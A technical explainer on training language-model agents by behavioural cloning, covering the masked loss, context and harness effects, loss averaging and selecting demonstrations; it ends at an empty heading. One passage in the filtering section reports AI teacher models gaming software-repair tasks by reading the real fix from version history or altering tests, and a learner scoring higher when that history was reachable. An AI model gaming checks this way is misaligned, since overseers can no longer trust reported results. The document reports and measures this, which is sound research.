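# Behavioural cloning of language-model agents: training on expert actions, and how the context shapes the learned policy

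## Language-model agents, their histories and the experts they copy

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to do a task by copying someone who can already do it. Engineers record an expert at work and train a model to respond to each recorded situation with the action the expert took. The method goes back to self-driving experiments of the late 1980s. Since about 2021, researchers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to turn them into agents, which are programs that search the web, operate software or repair code over many steps. The expert may be a person or, more commonly now, a stronger language model.

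### From next-token probabilities to an agent

A language model works on tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software splits a text. For any sequence of tokens it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a longer output follows by multiplication. If c is the text the model starts from and a is an output of n tokens, then

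P(a | c) = P(a₁ | c) × P(a₂ | c, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | c, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

An agent's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible next actions. An action here means everything the model writes in one turn, including any reasoning before the command. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, suppose the shell command `grep parse_date`, which searches files for a name, were only two tokens long. If the model gave `grep` a probability of 0.5 as the first token, and `parse_date` a probability of 0.8 after `grep`, the whole command would have a probability of 0.4. Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) write the policy of their small agents in this form in *ZeroHero*.

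On its own, a language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions that the text requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, a note on what the sandbox permits, the current directory and the user's request. The model then writes either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again, so each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one. Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the harness resends the full history at every step. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user and calls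 no tool.

### A repair, step by step

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes when someone leaves the date field empty. The instruction is the user's report, with a request to fix the fault and keep the existing tests passing. An expert might handle it like this:

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the code for `parse_date` | Two matches, in `dates.py` and `test_dates.py` |
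| 2 | Open `dates.py` | The text of the file, where `parse_date` splits its input without checking that there is any |
| 3 | Edit the function so that empty input returns no date | "File saved" |
| 4 | Run the tests | All tests pass |
| 5 | Tell the user what changed | None: the episode ends |

The instruction and the two right-hand columns, read in order, make up the trajectory. The history at any step is everything before that step except the instruction. Real repairs are much longer. In *Open-SWE-Traces*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) collected trajectories from language models fixing faults in public code. The average length ranged from 58 to 131 turns, depending on the harness and on whether the model reasoned before acting. At roughly 230 to 310 tokens a turn, the model writes something like 18,000 to 31,000 tokens per attempt, not counting what the tools return.

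Theories of imitation usually refer to states where the table has observations. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as a function from states to actions, in a world where the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Chess comes close to this, because the position on the board is nearly all a player needs. In the repair, the true state is the entire contents of the repository and the machine, and a model receives only fragments of it. After step 3 the latest observation is "File saved", which doesn't show which file was saved, what the user wanted or which tests matter. That information is earlier in the record. A language-model agent therefore uses the recorded history in place of the state. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), for example, each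 expert action depends on the instruction, the current description of the environment and every earlier description and action.

A model's context is what it receives before it acts, and a harness may build it from less than the full history. Every model has a context window, a limit on the tokens it can handle in one call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can exhaust it. Bolin explains that once the accumulated record passes a threshold, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter list of items that stands for it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of Chinese open models, classes context management as part of the environment, alongside the files and the tools. This is sensible, since the model has no more control over what a harness deletes than over what a test prints.

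### Copying an expert, and learning from reward

Behavioural cloning of a language-model agent takes an expert's trajectories and raises the probability that the learner gives each expert action in the context that preceded it. In the repair, one training example has the instruction, the search and the search results as its context, and opening `dates.py` as its target. The training loss adds up how improbable each of the expert's tokens is under the learner. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a pretrained model on example outputs. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats SFT on expert trajectories, imitation learning and behaviour cloning as names for the same method.

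In reinforcement learning, the agent tries the repair itself, something such as the tests scores the result, and training makes the actions of high-scoring attempts more probable. This requires no expert demonstrations, and the agent isn't limited to an expert's level. But it does require a reward, and many tasks have no dependable one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a web form that appears to go through without showing the agent whether it filled in each field correctly. Cloning needs no reward and has a target for every token. However, the learner never sees the results of its own actions during training, and once in use its mistakes can lead it into situations absent from the expert's data, a problem known as covariate shift.

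Sorokin and colleagues used behavioural cloning first and then reinforcement learning, so it is fairly easy to see what each contributed. They took small models with random initial weights, between 5 and 50 million parameters, and trained them on successful trajectories from much larger models. In WebShop, a simulated online store, clones trained on the smallest set of demonstrations completed between 0.8% and 3.4% of purchases. On the largest set, the 10-million-parameter clone reached 56.8%, against 70% for the expert. Starting from a clone trained on about half as much data, reinforcement learning raised success to 67.2% at best, in a variant that kept some expert supervision of the agent's language. In Crafter, a survival game with 22 possible achievements, the best clones averaged under 9 per episode and the expert averaged 12. After reinforcement learning, a 5-million-parameter agent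 averaged 14.3. The scores after reinforcement learning come from the training runs, so they may somewhat overstate the agents' performance, but in Crafter the agent plainly outperformed the expert.

### From steering wheels to web browsers

Gavenski and colleagues trace behavioural cloning to Dean Pomerleau, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. His 1988 paper *ALVINN* describes a neural network that took in a coarse camera image and range-finder readings and put out a steering direction. It learned from 1,200 simulated road scenes, each labelled with the correct direction, and then drove a converted van along 400 metres of wooded path at half a metre per second. A few years later, his *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described training the network to copy a human driver instead. The network trained on live camera images while the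 person drove, with the person's steering as the target, and about five minutes of this was enough.

The 1988 network's only history was a single input unit indicating whether the road in the previous image was lighter or darker than its surroundings. Pomerleau set that unit at random early in training because its correct value rarely changes between frames, so the network could otherwise have learned just to copy its last output.

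The term "behavioural cloning" comes from related work on human operators. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe an experiment in which three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times, and a program turned the logs, about 90,000 events, into decision rules for an autopilot. Because pilots take a second or more to react, the experimenters paired each action with the aircraft's state from some time earlier, though they admitted that they had no way to know what had actually prompted the action. The resulting clones flew more smoothly than the pilots because the procedure removed the pilots' inconsistent corrections, but they could fail completely in situations outside the logs.

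WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing, brought behavioural cloning to language models. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected around 6,000 demonstrations of people using a text-based browser and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, with the people's commands (search, click, scroll, quote) as the targets. Without this step the model could not have used the browser, because it had not learned the format of valid commands. The model produced each command in a fresh context, with a written summary of the current situation as its only memory of earlier steps. Nakano and colleagues then trained a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and used it to pick the best of 64 answers from the clone. People preferred these to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues reasoned that imitation alone should not be expected to exceed 50%,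 though it might if the clone were less erratic than the people it copied, as had happened with the pilots.

By 2023 the expert was usually another model. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on a mix of general conversation and 1,866 trajectories from six kinds of task, mostly generated by GPT-4. The trajectories were short, averaging 5.24 turns. The largest resulting model did about as well as GPT-3.5 on kinds of task that were not in the training set. Much of the visible change was a drop in formatting errors, repeated outputs and refusals, which Zeng and colleagues took as a sign that Llama 2 already had the underlying ability before fine-tuning. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) used only 500 GPT-4 trajectories to improve the smallest Llama 2 model's performance on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, by 77%.

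### The method in 2025 and 2026

Cloning now has two main uses. One is to pass a strong model's behaviour to a smaller, cheaper one. For open software-engineering agents, *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) calls SFT on long trajectories from a stronger model the dominant method. Ahmad and colleagues collected 207,489 trajectories from two open models that resolve 80.2% and 72.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python faults. The learners have 30 billion parameters. After training on the trajectories without reasoning, a general instruction-following model rose from 22.0% to 56.0%, and a sibling already specialised for code rose from 50.0% to 57.0%, with all four scores measured in versions of the same harness. The best learner, trained on the full set, reached 61.7% in another harness, still well short of either expert.

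The other use of behavioural cloning is as a first stage before reinforcement learning. *OriGent* (2026), a project on hardware engineering, trains a 35-billion-parameter model on 8,447 trajectories from DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, each with a final change that passed its tests, and then applies reinforcement learning. The company Reflection follows much the same order at the largest scale, with an SFT phase before a reinforcement-learning run of more than 100 million attempts (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, finds the same sequence in the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. R1 goes through the sequence twice, and its second round of imitation uses the best outputs of the model from the first round of reinforcement learning.

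SFT comes before reinforcement learning mostly for practical reasons. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the agent already does some of the time, and a model that cannot form a valid tool call gets little reward to learn from. In *NINJA* (2026), a system for finding which code an issue concerns, the untrained model sometimes broke the required format or wrote tool calls that failed to run. SFT before reinforcement learning gave the better final agent.

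### What the context has to do with it

A cloned policy assigns probabilities to actions given a context, so what it learns depends on the text before each expert action. Suppose the search results in the earlier repair are deleted from every training example. The target at step 2 is still to open `dates.py`, but nothing in the context now points to that file, so training rewards the learner for guessing it. If training instead uses the full record, and a harness drops the search results only when the finished model is at work, the model may well search again. Deleting the results during training changes what the policy learns, while dropping them afterwards only tests what it has already learned, so a result from one experiment cannot substitute for a result from the other.

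Some developers try to keep the two contexts identical. *Navalia* (2026), an agent for analysing documents, runs in a harness that discards the oldest turns first, and its training examples reproduce exactly the context that was visible when the trajectory was generated. Performance can fall considerably when the contexts differ. Ahmad and colleagues ran the same finished model in two harnesses on a multilingual set of repairs. It resolved 57.1% in the first and 48.4% in the second, where it looped until it ran out of turns in 5–10% of cases. In the first harness, switching on the model's reasoning mode in its prompt template lowered the score from 57.1% to 47.6%. The training data had included both harnesses and both modes. But a harness also decides how tools work and how much of a long output to cut, so the gap between the two harnesses cannot be attributed to the wording of the prompt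 alone.

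## From a recorded trajectory to a training loss

The training loss for a cloned agent follows from the aim of making the expert's recorded trajectories as probable as possible under the learner. The derivation shows where the context enters and what the learner would do if training succeeded completely.

### From the trajectory's probability to a masked loss

Write x for the instruction, A₁ to Aₙ for the expert's actions, and O₁ to Oₙ for the observations that followed them. Each part of a trajectory depends only on what came before it, so the probability of the whole is a product:

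P(x, A₁, O₁, …, Aₙ, Oₙ) = P(x) × π(A₁ | c₁) × E(O₁ | x, A₁) × π(A₂ | c₂) × E(O₂ | x, A₁, O₁, A₂) × …

Here π is the learner's policy, cₜ is the context the learner receives at turn t, and E is the environment's probability of returning a particular observation. In the calendar repair, π(A₂ | c₂) is the learner's probability of opening `dates.py` given the user's report, the search and its two matches. The next term is the probability that the computer then returns that file's text.

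Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the π terms in that sum depend on the learner's weights, which the formulas below call θ. The user would have written the same report, and the computer would have answered the same commands, whatever the weights were. Those terms add a constant that has no effect on which weights are best, so they drop out, leaving the quantity to minimise:

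− [log π(A₁ | c₁) + log π(A₂ | c₂) + … + log π(Aₙ | cₙ)]

*From Novice to Expert* (Deng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) starts directly from the product of action terms. Observations are also text, so a language model could learn to predict them too, but whether to train it to do so is a separate choice.

Each action is a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are all the tokens of the trajectory in order, from the first word of the instruction to the last word of the final message, the loss becomes

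L(θ) = − Σₖ mₖ log p(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁; θ)

Here p is the learner's probability for the token at position k, given all the tokens before it. The loss mask mₖ is 1 if that token belongs to one of the expert's actions and 0 otherwise, Σₖ sums over all positions, and the logarithm is natural. In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) train an image-editing agent with this loss, setting the mask to 1 on reasoning and tool calls and 0 on the user's text and the tools' output. Tokens with a mask of 0 stay in the context for later tokens, so the learner still reads the search results but isn't trained to write them.

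### Teacher forcing and the single pass

The tokens to the right of the bar are always the recorded ones. If the learner gives `find` the highest probability as the first token but the expert wrote `grep`, the learner still predicts the second token given `grep`. With this practice, called teacher forcing, training needs no working environment. Guo and colleagues stored the result of every tool call when they built their set of about 5,000 examples, and ran no tools during training.

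Teacher forcing also makes training fast. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, predicts the next token at every position in a sequence, using only that position and earlier ones. When the model generates text, it must finish each token before starting the next. A recorded trajectory already contains all the tokens, so a single pass through the network predicts every token of every turn. The training software then compares each prediction with the token that comes next in the recording. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training tool, says that positions to be ignored carry the label −100 by default.

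In that single pass, the model predicts the fourth action from the instruction and the first three actions and observations, just as it would if the fourth action were a separate training example. *Efficient Single-Pass Training for Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Goru, Mehta and Jain, 2025) shows that for ordinary conversations, one pass gives the same total loss as a separate pass for each turn. This is why *KnowCoder-A1* (2025), an agent that answers questions from structured databases, learns from whole trajectories. Splitting them into steps would mean either reprocessing the full history at each step, which is slow, or keeping only a short part of it and losing information from earlier turns.

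### The policy that minimises the loss

Suppose there were unlimited demonstrations and the learner could represent any policy at all. Take one context c, and let q(A | c) be the proportion of cases with that context in which the expert took action A. The average loss in that context is then

− Σ q(A | c) log π(A | c) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π)

where the sum runs over all possible actions. H(q), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the expert is to someone who knows only c, and training cannot change it. KL(q ‖ π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the expert's, and is zero only when the two match. The loss is therefore lowest when π equals q, which means that the ideal clone takes each action as often as the expert did in the same context. It isn't trained to pick the expert's most common action, or the best one. Nor does its loss reach zero,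 unless the expert is completely predictable from c.

Everything here depends on the context that training supplies, which may be less than the expert had. Let z stand for something the expert knew and the context omits. Then

q(A | c) = Σ P(z | c) × q(A | c, z)

with the sum over the possible values of z. In the earlier case of the deleted search results, suppose that `parse_date` was in `dates.py` in 60% of the examples that now look alike and in `utils.py` in 40%, and that the expert always opened the right file. The best possible learner opens `dates.py` with probability 0.6 and `utils.py` with probability 0.4. The expert was never in doubt, yet more data of the same kind won't make the clone any surer.

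Real datasets are far from this ideal. A context of 20,000 tokens almost never occurs twice, so each one usually has a single recorded action, and a learner that memorised the data would give that action a probability of 1. In practice, training produces an approximation to q that depends on how the network generalises between similar contexts and on how long the developers train it.

Changing the loss can change its minimum. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, tested a common addition to the loss, a penalty with weight λ for departing from the original model's predictions. They showed that adding this penalty is equivalent to training on a mixed target, which gives weight 1/(1 + λ) to the recorded token and the rest to the original model's distribution. With λ = 1, the ideal learner would be halfway between the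 expert and the original model.

### What a single token does to the model

At its last step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each score rises. For the token in the record, the gradient is the token's probability minus 1, and for every other token it is the token's probability. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient. If the expert wrote `grep` and the learner gave it a probability of 0.2, training pushes its score up with a strength of 0.8. It pushes the other tokens' scores down with the same total strength, divided in proportion to their probabilities. If `grep` had already had a probability of 0.9, both pushes would have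 been 0.1.

The loss on the expert's token is 0.11 when the learner gives it a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 at 0.5. It reaches 4.6 at 0.01 and 9.2 at 0.0001, and has no upper limit. A learner that spreads its probability evenly over ten plausible commands has a loss of 2.3, whichever of them the expert chose. If it is almost certain of the wrong command, its loss can be several times as high, and most of the downward push on the logits falls on that command.

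When a context occurs once, this gradient drives the recorded token towards a probability of 1. But if the expert began with `grep` in seven cases out of ten and with `find` in the other three, the pushes balance when `grep` has a probability of 0.7, because seven upward pushes of 0.3 cancel three downward pushes of 0.7. *Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* argues that the gradient drives every recorded token towards 1 and collapses the distribution, but when a cloned policy does collapse, sparse data and overlong training are more likely causes than the form of the loss.

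Most tokens in a fluent text are easy to predict, so a small share of them provides most of the training signal. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) examined models trained on long reasoning traces and found this pattern in their losses. Among the 10% of tokens with the highest loss, the most common words were those that turn an argument in a new direction, while the details inside a step were easier to predict. Something similar seems to hold for agents. Li and colleagues tried a variant of SFT that multiplies each token's loss by the learner's probability for it, so that surprising tokens count for less. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 software-engineering trajectories and gave it three attempts at each test task. The original model solved 54 tasks and ordinary cloning raised this to 59, but the variant solved only 40. Li and colleagues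 suggest that the improbable tokens include both matters of style and the agent's key decisions, so a model trained to play down the style also loses the decisions.

Their alternative adjusts whole turns. It gives the original model a hint about the coming action and measures how much the hint raises the probability of the turn's tokens. Turns that the hint largely explains get a target close to the recorded tokens, while turns that remain unlikely even with the hint get a target closer to the original model's predictions. This method also solved 59 tasks, and it lowered the model's scores on other kinds of test less.

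### How averaging decides what dominates

The formula above sums the losses of all the tokens, but they can also be averaged in several ways, and the choice affects what training emphasises. Suppose a trajectory has two actions. The first has four tokens, because the expert reasoned briefly before the command, and the second has one.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's probabilities | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.2 |
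| Losses | 0.11, 0.22, 0.69, 0.11 | 1.61 |
| Sum | 1.13 | 1.61 |
| Mean | 0.28 | 1.61 |

The summed loss is about 2.74, and dividing it by the five tokens gives a mean per token of 0.55. Averaging within each action and then across the two actions gives 0.95. The sum and the mean per token differ only in scale. Both weight every token equally, so action 2, with its one token, has a fifth of the total weight. In the mean of per-turn means, action 2 has half the weight, so its token counts four times as much as any token of action 1, and training adjusts the model correspondingly more to correct it.

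Turns in real trajectories vary much more in length. If one turn contains 400 tokens of reasoning and another is a bare command of 20, averaging the loss over tokens gives the first turn 20 times the weight of the second, although choosing the right command may matter just as much. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), a project on embodied agents, keeps this weighting by length for imitation. It sums the loss over each trajectory, so longer demonstrations contribute proportionally more. For reinforcement learning, it switches to a mean within each trajectory, because a single score for the whole attempt multiplies every token's term in the loss, and long attempts would otherwise dominate.

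*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a large open model, gives an example of the problem. After one stage of SFT, the model had become much worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. The developers divided SFT into two stages. In the first, they averaged the loss over all the output tokens in a batch, which favours long reasoning. In the second, they averaged within each conversation and then across conversations. Performance on short outputs recovered, and the model kept its reasoning ability. However, the second stage also added training examples of up to 512,000 tokens, so the change in averaging may not explain all of the recovery.

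Some developers average the loss over smaller units. *Progress-Aware On-Policy Distillation for Multimodal Agents* (2026) averages within each turn, with the stated aim of stopping long responses from dominating. It does this in on-policy distillation, where a teacher scores the learner's own output, but the arithmetic is the same for cloning. Within a turn, a short tool call still has fewer tokens than the reasoning. *PACT* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, therefore averages reasoning tokens and tool-call tokens separately and gives the tool-call average its own weight. As training proceeds, PACT supervises a progressively shorter opening section of each reasoning trace. It also lowers the tool-call weight, since the expert's call may be one of several that would have worked.

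Averaging by turn biases the policy towards short actions, because dividing an action's loss by its length gives short actions more weight than their frequency warrants. If the expert responds to a context with a 10-token command half the time and a 30-token command the other half, the argument about the minimum implies that the policy minimising the per-turn loss chooses the short command 75% of the time. Averaging within each conversation similarly favours actions from short trajectories. Averaging over all the tokens in a large batch almost entirely avoids these biases, but it lets long turns dominate the loss.

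### Building the training examples

A recorded trajectory usually starts as a list of messages, but computing the loss requires a sequence of tokens with a mask. The conversion goes roughly as follows.

1. Render the messages in the learner's chat template. This is a small program, distributed with the model, that turns a list of messages into one string with markers for who is writing. Trajectories from another model need translating first, including the names, arguments and delimiters of the tool calls.
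2. Convert the string to tokens with the learner's own tokeniser.
3. Make sure that each action ends with the token that the template uses to close a turn. The learner needs to produce this token to stop writing and let the harness run the command.
4. Set the mask to 1 on the tokens of each action, including the closing token, and to 0 elsewhere.
5. Decode only the tokens whose mask is 1, and read the result. For the calendar repair, it should contain the five actions and nothing else.

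Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends labelling each segment as the software assembles the trajectory, since it is hard to tell afterwards which parts of a flattened string the expert wrote. He also recommends checking automatically that the mask is as long as the token sequence, that it isn't all zeros, and that every tool result has a mask of 0. The final inspection by eye takes about thirty seconds, by his estimate, and catches errors that can waste days.

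These errors are easy to miss because a faulty run can look normal. Hugging Face's tool has a setting that restricts the loss to the model's own messages, which it finds using special markers in the chat template. Verma reports that the template for the Qwen3.5 models lacked these markers. Some versions of the software stopped with an error, but others produced a mask of all zeros and kept running without teaching the model anything. Volunteers offered to add the markers, but the Qwen team declined, saying that the training software should handle masking. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* now lists Qwen3.5 among the families for which the library supplies a corrected template, so the problem mainly affects older versions of the software and unlisted models.

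According to Hugging Face, some Qwen base models come with a chat template, but the developer must specify the matching end-of-sequence token. If the token doesn't match the template, the trained model may not end its responses properly. Hugging Face also warns that truncating long examples can delete the tokens that represent images, and advises turning truncation off for models that take images as input.

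A subtler fault occurs when a template renders the same message differently depending on what follows it. Hugging Face gives an example in which Qwen3 is asked to multiply two numbers. The template puts an empty pair of reasoning tags before the model's tool call when the call is the last message, but omits them once the tool's result follows. A developer who renders the finished conversation therefore trains the model on a tool call without the tags. The change in rendering also breaks software that finds a tool result's tokens by comparing the text rendered with and without that result. The library's corrected templates render earlier messages the same way whatever follows.

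### When one pass is no longer enough

The single pass works only if each context is the beginning of the next one. Many reasoning models break this rule by design. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains that Qwen3's template keeps the reasoning written after the latest message from an actual user and deletes all earlier reasoning. The calendar repair has only one user message, so all the reasoning stays in the context and one pass is still exact. If the user then asks for a check on badly formatted dates as well, the context for the next action will contain none of the reasoning from the first repair.

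No single text now works for training. If it includes the earlier reasoning, the learner is trained to predict later actions from information it won't have when deployed. If it leaves the reasoning out, the learner gets no practice in writing it. The same problem occurs whenever a harness rewrites the history, for example when Codex replaces a long history with a shorter one.

The simplest remedy is to build a separate example for each turn, with exactly the context the model would have at that point. This is correct, but Goru and colleagues calculate that for a conversation of N similar turns, the compute required grows with N³, against N² for a single pass. Their alternative puts two copies of each response into one sequence. The first copy can draw on the reasoning that led to it, and only this copy and the reasoning count towards the loss. The second copy can't draw on the reasoning,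 and later turns draw on this copy instead of the first. A custom attention mask enforces this by controlling which tokens each position can draw on. The method also renumbers positions so that the distances between tokens match those when the model is in use. The compute required then grows with N² again, though the sequences are longer and the training software needs modification.

JetBrains split conversations into separate examples to train the reasoning version of its 12-billion-parameter model, Mellum 2. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions trained from the same base model and mix of data. For the version that answers directly, JetBrains discarded all reasoning and took the loss on every model turn in one pass. For the version that reasons first, only the last turn of each example and its reasoning count towards the loss, and the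 earlier turns serve as context. To get more from each conversation, JetBrains turned it into up to five examples, each with a different turn as the target. The first version trained on about 47 billion tokens and the second on about 167 billion, each over three rounds. Part of that increase is the reasoning text itself, and the exclusion of conversations without reasoning complicates the rest of the comparison.

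Once unfolding gives each example a single target turn, a mean per example is also a mean per turn. The limit of five matters more for agents than for chat. A trajectory of 58 turns, the shortest average that Ahmad and colleagues reported for their software repairs, would supply at most five actions to imitate, and the remaining turns would serve only as context.

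## Choosing the demonstrations and the tokens to imitate

The loss treats every recorded action with a mask of 1 as correct, whether the expert was skilful, lucky or mistaken. Developers can compensate for this by choosing which trajectories to train on and which tokens in each one count towards the loss.

### People and models as experts

Recordings of people, such as those behind WebGPT, are the obvious source of demonstrations for tasks that no model can do yet. Developers publish their software repairs, but an agent can't learn how to search, open files and run tests from the finished change alone. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* that the training part of SWE-bench has 19,008 tasks with the developer's final change and none of the steps that led to it.

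A stronger model leaves a complete record. It works inside the harness, writes commands in the format the harness accepts, and can attempt thousands of tasks. Its record also suits the loss better, because the model's information about a particular task comes from its context, and a learner with the same context has the same evidence. A person repairing the calendar program may remember a similar crash or glance at another window, and none of this reaches the log, so a clone can only average over it. A smaller learner may still lack the stronger model's general knowledge.

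Human logs also lack thoughts. They record only clicks and commands, so a learner that is supposed to reason before acting has no reasoning to imitate. *R2E-Gym* (2025), a project on software agents, used the expert's thoughts as training targets along with its actions, and found that including the thoughts improved performance significantly. Developers therefore often get a model to write the missing thoughts. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used data in which GPT-4 had written a thought for each step of the tasks that already came with expert actions.

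Reasoning added afterwards is a reconstruction by a writer who already knows which action it has to justify. Su, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ACC*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 write reasoning for tasks with known answers. Without seeing the answers, the model solved nearly all the search questions, about half the database questions and only about 10% of the software repairs, so for the repairs they showed it the correct fix and asked for reasoning that led to it. This gave them a trace for every task, but no assurance that the model could have found the fix by that reasoning without being shown it.

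Such reasoning can refer to things the agent has not yet seen. In the calendar repair, a thought written before the search might already place the fault in `dates.py`. Imitating it would teach the learner to name a faulty file before looking for one. *From Patches to Trajectories* measured the effect of this kind of error in model-written trajectories. Its method uses the developer's real fix to edit a teacher's steps, and rejects any edit that relies on a file or a cause not yet revealed in the record. Without that check, the 32-billion-parameter learner's success on SWE-bench Verified fell from 50.4% to 43.2%.

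### Keeping only the attempts that pass

Teachers sometimes fail, so most developers use rejection sampling to filter the teachers' attempts. In *SWE-smith* (2025), a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempts each repair in the SWE-agent harness, and the learner trains only on attempts that resolve the issue. Pan and colleagues call the same procedure filtered behaviour cloning. The filter can require more than passing a set of tests. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the teacher to train agents to do statistical analysis. They kept an attempt only if its conclusion matched the known answer and any p-value it reported was close to the correct one. They also removed text that gave away the answer key. This left 3,851 of 4,611 attempts.

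Filtering changes the policy that the learner imitates. If S is the event that an attempt passes, Bayes' rule gives the new target in a context c:

q(A | c, S) = q(A | c) × P(S | c, A) / P(S | c)

Suppose an expert edits one of two functions, choosing each half the time. Editing the first succeeds in 80% of attempts and editing the second in 20%. If we keep only the successful attempts, four in five contain the first edit, so a clone trained on them can choose better than the expert did.

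The method's weakness is that an action's weight in the formula depends only on how the whole attempt ended. A needless second look at a file hardly affects the outcome, so it stays in the data about as often as before. An agent that guesses at `dates.py` without searching passes whenever the guess is right. *From Patches to Trajectories* examined the trajectories that the filter kept on one set of real repairs, with Qwen3-Coder-480B as the teacher. In 7.6% of them, the teacher had used all 100 permitted steps without finishing and had passed the tests more or less by accident. Of the file views, 6.8% repeated something already seen. The teacher never passed on 70.2% of the tasks, so the hardest tasks supplied no training data.

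Teachers sometimes succeed by cheating. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, noticed their teacher looking up the real fix in the project's version history, and deleted the later history before collecting more attempts. They also dropped low-quality successes, such as those where the teacher had altered the tests. Dropping these cut the training set from about 14,600 trajectories to 14,100, and the learner's score rose from 40.4% to 41.0%. That gain is three tasks out of 500, so it may be chance. A learner trained on cleaned demonstrations can still benefit from cheating. The finished 32-billion-parameter learner scored 57.6% on copies of the benchmark that left the later history accessible, and 52.6% on copies that did not.

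Failed attempts are more useful than their exclusion suggests. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,000 successful trajectories from the SWE-smith collection, and separately on 5,000 failed ones. The untrained model resolved 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on successes raised this to 30.9%, and training on failures raised it to 28.5%, averaged over three training runs. Training on failures therefore produced about 90% of the improvement that training on successes did. Much of what the model learns is probably basic skills, such as how to search, edit a file and reach the end of a task, and a failed attempt demonstrates most of these too. When Slinko and colleagues checked 20 trajectories by hand, they classed at most 24% of the steps as mistakes, even in the failures.

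### How many trajectories, and of which tasks

Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 tasks based on real bugs in 11 Python projects. Each task has a working environment and tests, and setting up the environments took about 200 hours of human work. They then used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce 491 successful trajectories, averaging about 19 turns. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on these trajectories raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. Before training, the model repeated the same action three times in a row on 29.4% of the tasks, and training made this less common. Performance was still rising at 491 trajectories, but the cost of sampling kept the researchers from collecting more.

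The later *R2E-Gym* reached 34.4% with the same type and size of model. Tao and colleagues list its training set as about 3,300 trajectories from 10 projects. The earlier training set drew on a similarly small number of projects, so the larger number of trajectories probably explains much of the difference, although the tasks and the harness also changed. *SWE-Dev* (2025) varied the number of trajectories within a single study. Its 7-billion-parameter model resolved 13.0% of tasks after training on 574 trajectories and improved with more. A 32-billion-parameter model gained more from the extra data.

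The effect of variety is harder to isolate. Nearly a third of SWE-Gym's tasks come from a single project, the data-analysis library pandas. SWE-smith makes up for the shortage of real bugs by adding bugs to working code. For example, a language model may rewrite a function from its description alone, or a program may delete a condition or swap an operator. This produced 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. But *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), which draws on 5,200 real projects, found that SWE-smith's tasks are heavily skewed towards logic errors and include few bugs of other kinds, such as mismatches in how one component calls another.

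Tao and colleagues mixed the two kinds of task:

| | Real faults | Inserted bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18,409 | 13,710 |
| Files changed by the correct fix, on average | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Lines changed by the correct fix, on average | 138 | 18.8 |
| Successful trajectories | 5,010 | 9,100 |

The artificial tasks are much easier, so they supply most of the successes. When Tao and colleagues added them to a fixed group of projects, the learner's score rose. But each addition also increased the number of trajectories, so the result is better evidence for adding these tasks than for the value of variety itself.

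### Attempts per task, and whose attempts

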